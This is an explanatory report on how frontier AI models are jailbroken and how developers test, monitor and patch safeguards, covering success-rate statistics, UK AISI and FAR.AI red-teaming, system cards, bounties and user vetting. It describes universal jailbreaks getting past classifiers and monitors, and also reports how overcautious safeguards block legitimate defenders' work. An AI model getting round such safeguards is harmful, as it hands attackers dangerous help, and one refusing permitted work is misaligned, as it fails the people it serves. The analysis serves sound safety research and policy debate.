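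Real attempts aren't independent, however. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack works 70 percent of the time on 2 percent of harmful requests and never on the rest. The average is still 1.4 percent per attempt, but 50 tries on a randomly chosen request would succeed only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent if attempts were independent.

Gray Swan's larger set of totals suggests that real successes are also concentrated. Its 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, a participant who sent only 100 would have had a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at all. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill between participants and in robustness between models probably explain a good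 part of the gap.

Franco's tree search gives similar evidence. It ran for up to three rounds. Before the judges' review, it had recorded 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 of them in the first round. If every round had the same small chance of success on every request, the later rounds would each have added about as many. They added fewer because the easy requests succeeded early and the remaining ones were harder.

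Clustering helps the defender against people who try at random, but it can help an attacker who finds a weak spot. That attacker's next attempt has a better than 1.4 percent chance of success, because they can reuse what worked with slight changes. They can also share it with others. An attack that works on one model is more likely to work on another. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that 15 to 50 percent of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests on AI agents also worked on other models.

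Bans for repeated abuse matter because they limit k. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a probability b of getting the account banned. An attempt can then end the attack in success, with probability p, or in a ban, with probability (1 − p) × b. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 1.4 percent and b at 5 percent, an attacker who never stops trying has a 22 percent chance of succeeding before being banned. If b is 20 percent, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed. The ban rates are invented, and the formula again assumes independence, but the example shows why a developer can gain as much from noticing failed attempts as from preventing a few more successes.

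The attacker can open another account. With three accounts, the 22 percent rises to about 53 percent and the 7 percent to about 19 percent. Bans are therefore much more useful when accounts are hard to get, for example because the developer checks identities or notices the same person coming back. OpenAI gives higher-risk accounts a more cautious model, which can lower p for someone whose earlier attempts looked suspicious.

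Published success rates mostly leave these measures out. Contest organisers invite people to attack, and Franco notes that his tests don't model a product's monitoring. An ordinary attacker may therefore succeed less often than the rates suggest, at least against a developer that enforces its rules. The developer of a model with published weights has no account to ban.

### Are smarter models safer?

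UK AISI tested whether more capable models are better at recognising manipulation. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a contest it ran with Gray Swan in the spring of 2025. Participants in the contest made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

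GPQA scores were only weakly related to robustness, accounting for about 10 percent of the differences between models (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies describes the trend as slightly positive. If the comparison covered all 22 models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* also reported that security in the contest had little connection to model size, ability or longer reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fairly old model, was among the more robust. The contest tested AI agents and included prompt injection, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

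A newer version of a model can evidently improve in one area and stay the same or get worse in others. Fable 5.1 seems easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Grok 4.5 fixed the weakness in biology, where expert combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but Timm and colleagues found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

The best evidence that capability helps models resist jailbreaks comes from reasoning. Timm and colleagues found that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to detect the manipulation and a monitor has more text to check. An independent researcher found the same pattern by turning Kimi K3's reasoning on and off. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* lists the rise of reasoning among the developments that changed the view of Adam Gleave,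 FAR.AI's chief executive, who had long been pessimistic about defences. But in FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were both jailbroken hundreds of times even at their highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI's latest models became much better at resisting jailbreaks in a short time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable, but OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques aimed at robustness. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the cyber domain, even though the model failed to refuse 41 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests. The two sets of tests differ, but the filters around the model are probably much of the reason FAR.AI found none.

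FAR.AI's results fit Davies' view that spending on safeguards matters more than capability, since Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood the attacks, had been developing layered defences for at least a year. But companies that spend more on safeguards may also build better models, so the two effects are hard to separate when comparing developers. Davies' comparison of subjects avoids that problem because it involves only one model, with the same capability throughout. His team took five hours to jailbreak it on biology and ten minutes on other subjects.

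## Why does the public find what testers missed?

Often the testers didn't miss anything. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in two OpenAI models before their general release, and OpenAI released both models after working on fixes. When the public does find something new, it is partly because far more people are trying. They also try different things than testers do, sometimes on a system that has changed since the tests.

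### What testers found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak got prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI mentions the fault only in that version, though The Decoder reported it in the deployed one, which would be more serious.

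OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside red-teamers and reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they found. It describes UK AISI's test separately, so this claim may not cover the six-hour jailbreak. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, UK AISI had broken its safeguards and had not been able to confirm the repair.

The next model went through more testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports several rounds in which UK AISI attacked the safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate these jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

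The institute's testers had a lot of help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and the classifiers' verdicts on each attempt in real time. That probably explains part of why their results differed from those of FAR.AI, which used fixed prompts without this access and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that same month.

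OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single A100, the chip OpenAI uses as its unit. It tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

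The fall from 83 to 10 percent is partly due to the length of the tasks, since the attack had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of interactions with software tools. The later zero applies only to this one attack, and UK AISI's results suggest that the search hadn't found every universal jailbreak.

OpenAI's figures for its monitoring system also suggest why testers kept succeeding. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cyber ones. For cyber, the figure was 74.9 percent for prompts and 79.8 percent for the model's answers. If these describe two checks on the same cases, and the checks missed independently, together they would catch

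1 − (0.251 × 0.202) = 0.949

or about 95 percent. The actual 80.6 percent would then mean that the two checks mostly miss the same cases, and that the second adds little protection.

### Why OpenAI released them anyway

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, so it doesn't treat their existence as a reason to withhold a release. It aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. For GPT-5.5, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. These safeguards included bans on abusive accounts and a monitor that restricted the most sensitive cyber work to vetted users. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor also gets past that restriction, so the group's conclusion depended heavily on a repair that UK AISI hadn't been able to check.

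OpenAI gave a fuller argument for releasing GPT-5.6. The model could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but in tests it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also judged that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access would help defenders more than attackers, at least for now. Severe harm would require a series of successful steps, and a safeguard could still stop the attack after one of them had succeeded.

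The argument about chains is weaker against jailbreaks that work throughout a long task, as some of UK AISI's did. OpenAI's better argument is that it designed the cyber safeguards largely to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking poorly defended targets in bulk. Few such people could match UK AISI's experts, but they wouldn't need to if someone published a finished jailbreak.

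Part of this case no longer applied by September. GPT-6 Astra could find new flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

### What a hundred thousand failures can show

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. A popular model has far more public users, and even a small share of them can make many more attempts than any team of testers. If the attempts are independent and each has the same small probability p of success, we can easily calculate how this difference affects what each group finds.

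The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If testers make 100,000 attempts and all of them fail, the real success rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, ten million public attempts would produce about 300 successes. The 3 in 100,000 figure comes from the rule of three, which gives a 95 percent upper bound like the one behind FAR.AI's cost estimate.

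The same reasoning gives the chance that each group finds a particular flaw. In the table, testers make 100,000 attempts and the public makes ten million. Ten million is a modest assumption, since Gray Swan has counted 5.7 million attempts by only 4,508 people.

| How often an attempt hits the flaw | Testers find it | The public would find it | Testers miss it and the public finds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
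| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

Testers reliably find the common flaws, and the rarest ones may escape everybody, so the public mostly finds flaws that fall in between. Suppose a model has 20 separate flaws, and one attempt in a million would hit any given one. Even if the testers and the developer did their jobs properly, the testers would find about two flaws, the developer would repair those two, and the public would then find nearly all of the other 18.

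### When the formula doesn't apply

Attempts are rarely independent, because people usually take one idea and reword it many times. The public bug bounty before Fable 5's launch drew about 100,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. If those attempts consisted of 100 ideas with 1,000 rewordings each, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, there would be only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the success rate would then be 3 in 100 ideas, which is much less reassuring than 3 in 100,000 attempts.

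Experts also study each failure and use it to plan the next attempt, so their chance of success rises as they go. This is why UK AISI could find in six hours what a very large number of casual attempts might not. The formula understates how much a few skilled testers can find, particularly when they can see how the classifiers respond.

The most important assumption is that testers and the public try the same kinds of requests. If testers never try a certain kind, no number of failures on other kinds can set an upper limit on its success rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one public attempt in 1,000 uses an approach no tester thought of, and that this approach works 1 percent of the time. Ten million public attempts would include 10,000 that use it, and about 100 of those would succeed. Testers could make a million attempts without seeing one such success. This may be why testers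 missed what Amazon found on Fable 5 by asking for code repairs.

OpenAI partly addresses this problem by testing new models on what people actually type. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy, before counting any protection from filters. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers. When OpenAI ran the same simulation with the older GPT-5.5 and compared the estimates with real use, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

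This method covers ordinary requests that a team of attackers wouldn't think to write. But the conversations all took place before the new model existed, so they can't include attacks that people invent in response to it. The estimates were also less accurate for the rarer kinds of violation, and a rare but serious jailbreak would be even harder to measure this way.

### Other subjects, later versions

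Developers focus most of their jailbreak testing on a few dangerous subjects. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked four private red-teaming companies to look for universal jailbreaks, and judged what they found by criteria for cybersecurity and biology. The companies worked for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. This work wasn't designed to look for jailbreaks on other subjects, such as getting the model to explain how to make a petrol bomb, which someone did with GPT-5.

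Sometimes users find a weakness at launch that the developer has already measured and published. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided prohibited gore in 70.8 percent of test conversations, down from 80.0 percent for GPT-5.5. The smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family avoided it in 58.5 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the rates in normal use should be much better.

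The system also changes during and after testing. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards throughout the month of outside testing, which was useful but spread the testers' hours over several versions. The final version always gets the least testing, and the last repair could introduce a new fault. GPT-5.5 is the clearest example, because UK AISI never got to check the final setup.

Developers also relax safeguards on purpose so that models refuse fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their filters and found that the share of harmless biology requests answered rose from 91.7 percent in the older model to 98.9 percent in the newer one. The share of safe answers to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8 to 94.3 percent. The change may well have been worth making, but it means that an older model's test results don't carry over to its successor.

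Developers also keep releasing new products built on a model they have already tested. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the GPT-6 family and started using Astra to run always-on agents called dots. It added appendices on all of them to Astra's system card. An agent that works all day gives an attacker different openings than a chat window does, even if both run the same model.

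### What fixed tests leave out

A fixed set of jailbreak prompts becomes less informative with age. Once a prompt is well known, developers can train against it, and a good score then mainly reflects that training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 relied on one such set, StrongREJECT, while attackers on launch day escalated gradually over several messages. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced it with a harder test in which an automated attacker probes the model, adapts and escalates during a conversation.

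OpenAI reported both kinds of test for Astra. The fixed set contained prompts written by models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that each model refused when tested without the product's other safeguards.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
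| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The way OpenAI built the test exaggerates the rise from 5.8 to 97.3 percent. The attackers were trying to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly, as OpenAI points out. Suppose two models each fail on 5 percent of all possible attacks, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, that model scores zero and the second scores 95 percent, even though the two are equally hard to break.

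OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce Astra's training data, so the high score can't come only from practice against one attacker's style. But that attacker had also targeted earlier models. The margins of error that OpenAI gives, such as 95.6 to 98.7 percent for the first biology figure, account only for chance in which prompts ended up in the set.

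The adaptive test is better evidence because the attacker responds to Astra's own answers. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models and that the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. The training is therefore more likely to help against unfamiliar jailbreaks too, though a human attacker may still try things that no automated one does.

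### Reading the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and systematic variations on them, no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. But when OpenAI's testers searched for new techniques, they found more jailbreaks that got help with exploits, even though the company describes Astra as its most robust model. OpenAI added mitigations and kept testing them.

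The four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unblock behaviour that the policy prohibits, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model kept. A technique that got one prohibited answer but made the model much less capable might not have counted. The companies' result therefore depends on these criteria, and it is consistent with OpenAI finding new jailbreaks in its own searches.

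The card's section on red-teaming for jailbreaks doesn't mention UK AISI, the team that had succeeded in every round against GPT-5.6. The institute may have tested Astra's safeguards without publishing the results, or it may not have tested them before launch. Readers therefore can't conclude that Astra withstood the testers who did best against its predecessor.

Astra's lower computing total also doesn't show that OpenAI tested it less than GPT-5.6. OpenAI gives about 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra and more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the Astra figure covers one part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its attackers had become more efficient.

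SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, down from 99 percent. OpenAI's own tests also showed an improvement in refusals, but the rate SecureBio found for Astra is well below the 97 or 98 percent in the table. SecureBio used its own requests and its own standard for what a model should refuse. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers that got through varied a lot in how risky they were.

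### Reading the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Claude Fable 5.1. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, the company describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's. It says it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks because of the model's abilities, while it worked to reduce false alarms. It had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak".

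Anthropic had made the same choice for Fable 5.1, and said at the time that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless and borderline requests. Because the wider margin is temporary, test results from launch may not apply to the safeguards a few months later. Narrowing the margin could let through jailbreaks that had failed in September.

"Critical" is the top level of the severity scale that Anthropic drafted over the summer. If the card uses that scale, the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, medium or low. It also covers only what Anthropic had found by the release date, so its value depends on who was looking and for how long. Anthropic made the same statement about Fable 5.1, which Franco found easy to jailbreak on psychological manipulation. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's statement appears among its cyber results.

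Elsewhere, the summary reports some declines. Compared with Opus 5, the new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in ones about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped with the largest share of legitimate and dual-use security tasks. Much of the protection against misuse must therefore come from the classifiers, and if a jailbreak defeated them, the model itself would be less likely to refuse.

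Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. But outside evaluation can cover many things besides jailbreaks. For example, the METR result that Anthropic summarised for Fable 5.1 was about whether the model could automate AI research.

### Comparing one developer's card with another's

System cards are most useful for following one developer's models over time, as long as the test stays the same. They are much less useful for deciding whether Astra or Opus 5.5 is harder to jailbreak, because the two developers report results that can't be converted into each other. OpenAI reports refusal rates on prompts written to beat its own older models, while Anthropic's summary reports the worst severity found.

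VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared Anthropic's 153-page system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. Anthropic relied on success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker that learned as it went, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. VentureBeat considered both measures valid but incomplete. In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot of what Anthropic's include.

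OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards because the full report contains details that could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the full report when it recommended the launch. Outsiders can see that OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, but they can't check that judgement against the full report.

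## What should testing before release be expected to do?

Developers, outside testers and their critics mostly agree that testing won't find every jailbreak. They disagree about what should happen to a model that testers have broken or expect someone to break soon. Some would hold it back until the safeguards improve. Others would release it as long as attacks take a lot of work and repairs are quick. OpenAI reserves the most dangerous abilities for users it has vetted. Many security professionals complain that heavy safeguards hinder them more than they hinder attackers.

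### Holding a model back

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the training delay.

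Under the release pause, a model that does badly in testing has to wait. Amodei proposes a similar law, with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

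The best evidence for making release depend on test results comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could check the fix for a universal jailbreak, and released GPT-5.6 while the institute still expected to find more jailbreaks. If OpenAI had treated these results as a reason to wait, it would have released both models later.

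But testing can only decide whether a model is released if there is a standard for passing. If the standard were "no jailbreaks", no frontier model would pass, since the institute has jailbroken every one it has reported on, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expect some jailbreaks to exist. In his statement about the pause, Amodei didn't give a figure for how good the classifiers have to become, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has met its own condition when it ends the pause.

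Anthropic has already both set a condition for releasing a model and judged whether it had met it. It at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release, Fortune (2026) reported, and said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. About two months after giving selected partners a preview, it decided that the safeguards were good enough and released Fable 5. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door", but the test results show that the safeguards were much stronger than this suggests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow down. A pause costs the company sales, which is some evidence that it is sincere. But Anthropic had first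 sold shares to the public 11 days before the announcement, and its new shareholders may not accept lost sales for long.

Other critics think a check at release comes too late. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both worry mainly about superintelligent AI, so their arguments go well beyond jailbreaks.

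Delaying a release won't expose every weakness, because some come to light only when people use the model for ordinary work, as Amazon's researchers did when they asked Fable 5 to repair code. If a developer would fix the same weaknesses with or without a delay, waiting prevents only the misuse that would have happened in that time, while everyone else goes without the model. Waiting therefore makes most sense where one successful jailbreak could do lasting damage, as with a biological weapon, because a fix afterwards would come too late.

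### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is a compromise in which a developer first gives the model to a small group and then widens access. According to TechSpot, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos from April 2026, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Giving defenders the model first helps a lot when attacks can be that fast.

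The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that staged release helps defenders, but they are little evidence about jailbreaks. The organisations had a less restricted model than the public later got, and they were looking for flaws in their own software, not in Anthropic's safeguards. Two days after Fable 5 came out with its new classifiers, Amazon reported getting past them. A developer that wanted to find jailbreaks through staged release would have to give the early group the same safeguards it planned for the public and invite attacks on them. No developer appears to have published a count of jailbreaks found during such a stage.

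### Making attacks expensive and short-lived

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that testing should make jailbreaks difficult to find. Anthropic says it wants to find major jailbreaks first, with its safety partners, so that it can fix them before criminals use them. On this view, testing succeeds if it finds the worst flaws and attackers then need days instead of minutes. The UK institute's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking take much longer.

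However, only the first attacker has to pay that cost, because others can reuse the finished jailbreak. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters as much as how hard it was to find:

successful uses ≈ uses per day × (days until the developer learns of it + days to confirm it + days to repair it)

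Suppose a developer takes 9 days to learn of a jailbreak, 2 to confirm it and 19 to repair it. The first two figures are invented, but 19 days is the time between Amazon's report and Anthropic's announcement of its new classifier. Cutting the confirmation time to half a day would reduce the 30-day total by 5 percent, while halving the repair time would reduce it by almost a third. If nobody tells the developer about the jailbreak, it may keep working indefinitely.

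**Standing bounties.** Reports of jailbreaks often don't reach the developer. Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

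Google says disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The evidence on retraining mostly supports their view for known jailbreak techniques.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for submissions or cover biology or chemistry.

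No study has compared year-round bounties with short ones, but Anthropic's week-long public contest in February 2025 hints that short ones can miss jailbreaks. All four winners succeeded in the last two days, so the safeguards would have looked unbroken if the contest had closed on the fifth day. A year-round bounty also covers later versions of the safeguards, which a contest before launch can't.

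Gleave and Barton-Cooper also want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers at once, and let researchers publish after a limited time. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers cooperate.

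In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels at all hours and sort new reports by urgency. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The plan is sensible, especially when someone has posted a jailbreak publicly, but there are no published response times to show whether it works.

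**Rapid retraining** has better evidence behind it. Anthropic says its new classifier stops almost every use of the technique Amazon reported. But the UK institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks as OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6. Retraining therefore seems to work well on known jailbreaks, but developers have to repeat it as new ones are found.

### Checking who the user is

A filter can't distinguish a criminal's request from a hired tester's, so OpenAI checks the user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, with example responses at each. In one example, the user wants code that exploits a published software flaw, to check that a repair works. In the next, the user wants to run the exploit against a live system.

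| Access level | Intended for | Writing the exploit | Running it on a live system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Blocks the request or offers safer help | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes it | Declines, and offers a safer check of systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted specialists, such as penetration testers | No example given | Complies |

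Even with Trusted Access, the safeguards block malicious work such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. Anthropic has a similar aim for the high-risk dual-use work it blocks on Fable 5.

By August, OpenAI had organised its programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Individual applicants need, among other things, identity checks and hardware security keys, small devices that make accounts harder to steal (OpenAI). In November the company added a more capable model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

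OpenAI supports its case for vetting users with examples and endorsements from partners such as Cisco and Intel. It doesn't give figures for how often it approves the wrong person or how often approved users misuse the models, so there is no public evidence yet that vetting reduces attacks.

Checking identity also solves only part of the problem. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity document helps with the first but not much with the other two. An honest professional's employee could misuse an account, and a real security company could attack a system it has no right to test.

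A more serious objection is that a jailbreak can make the vetting irrelevant. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and didn't intend it to be significantly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The public model therefore has much the same ability behind stricter safeguards. The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 used the wording of prompts to get past those safeguards, without relying on an approved account.

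Vetting users restricts access to an ability much better if the public model doesn't have that ability. Between April and June, outsiders couldn't prompt Mythos because no public product ran on it. Once Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, safeguards had to keep outsiders from using its restricted abilities. Verified access can reduce the number of legitimate users a developer blocks, but a public model with the same abilities still needs jailbreak testing.

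### What defenders lose

Moussouris and the other security specialists who opposed the June shutdown argue that heavy safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who gets blocked can reword the request, open another account or switch to a less guarded model, while a defender may have a deadline and a contract that specifies which tools to use. In the table, for example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 won't write a test that many defenders need.

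The complaint is partly well founded. Anthropic said it had made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. The claim that defenders lose more than attackers is plausible but unproven, because nobody has published a study that measures how much extra work the same safeguards create for each group.

Developers can reply that wrongly blocking a defender does less harm than helping an attacker. The defender usually loses time or gets help from a weaker model, but nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it. Some false alarms are also avoidable, as Anthropic showed when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. And the flaws that Mythos users found suggest that defenders benefit most from a strong model with fewer restrictions, which is an argument for vetting defenders for that access rather than weakening the safeguards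 for everyone.

This reply is weaker for people who can't easily get through the vetting. An independent researcher, or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software, may find it harder than a large bank to prove what they do. OpenAI offers some maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to its security tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These programmes may help, but a spending commitment doesn't show how many defenders still get blocked.

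Researchers who test the safeguards also object to the terms they are offered. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the non-disclosure agreement and pointed out that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a report. Moussouris asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company might not pay. If these terms keep good researchers away, developers will learn about fewer jailbreaks. Developers do have a reason for some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a set period.

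### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

These disputes are mostly about the best-guarded models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards deals with the simpler problem of developers who haven't adopted defences their competitors already use. Under version 1.0, a developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds covered can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard covers the static techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit and their combinations.

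Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to meet the Standard:

- Monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to comply even if the final answer is in code.
- Use probes on the model's internal activity.
- Put separate filters on requests and answers, and have them take the whole conversation into account.
- Train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's.
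- Test combinations of jailbreak techniques, not just single ones.

The Standard is achievable, since FAR.AI's attacks failed on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as well as on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no evidence yet that the Standard makes other developers improve, because FAR.AI ran these tests before publishing it.

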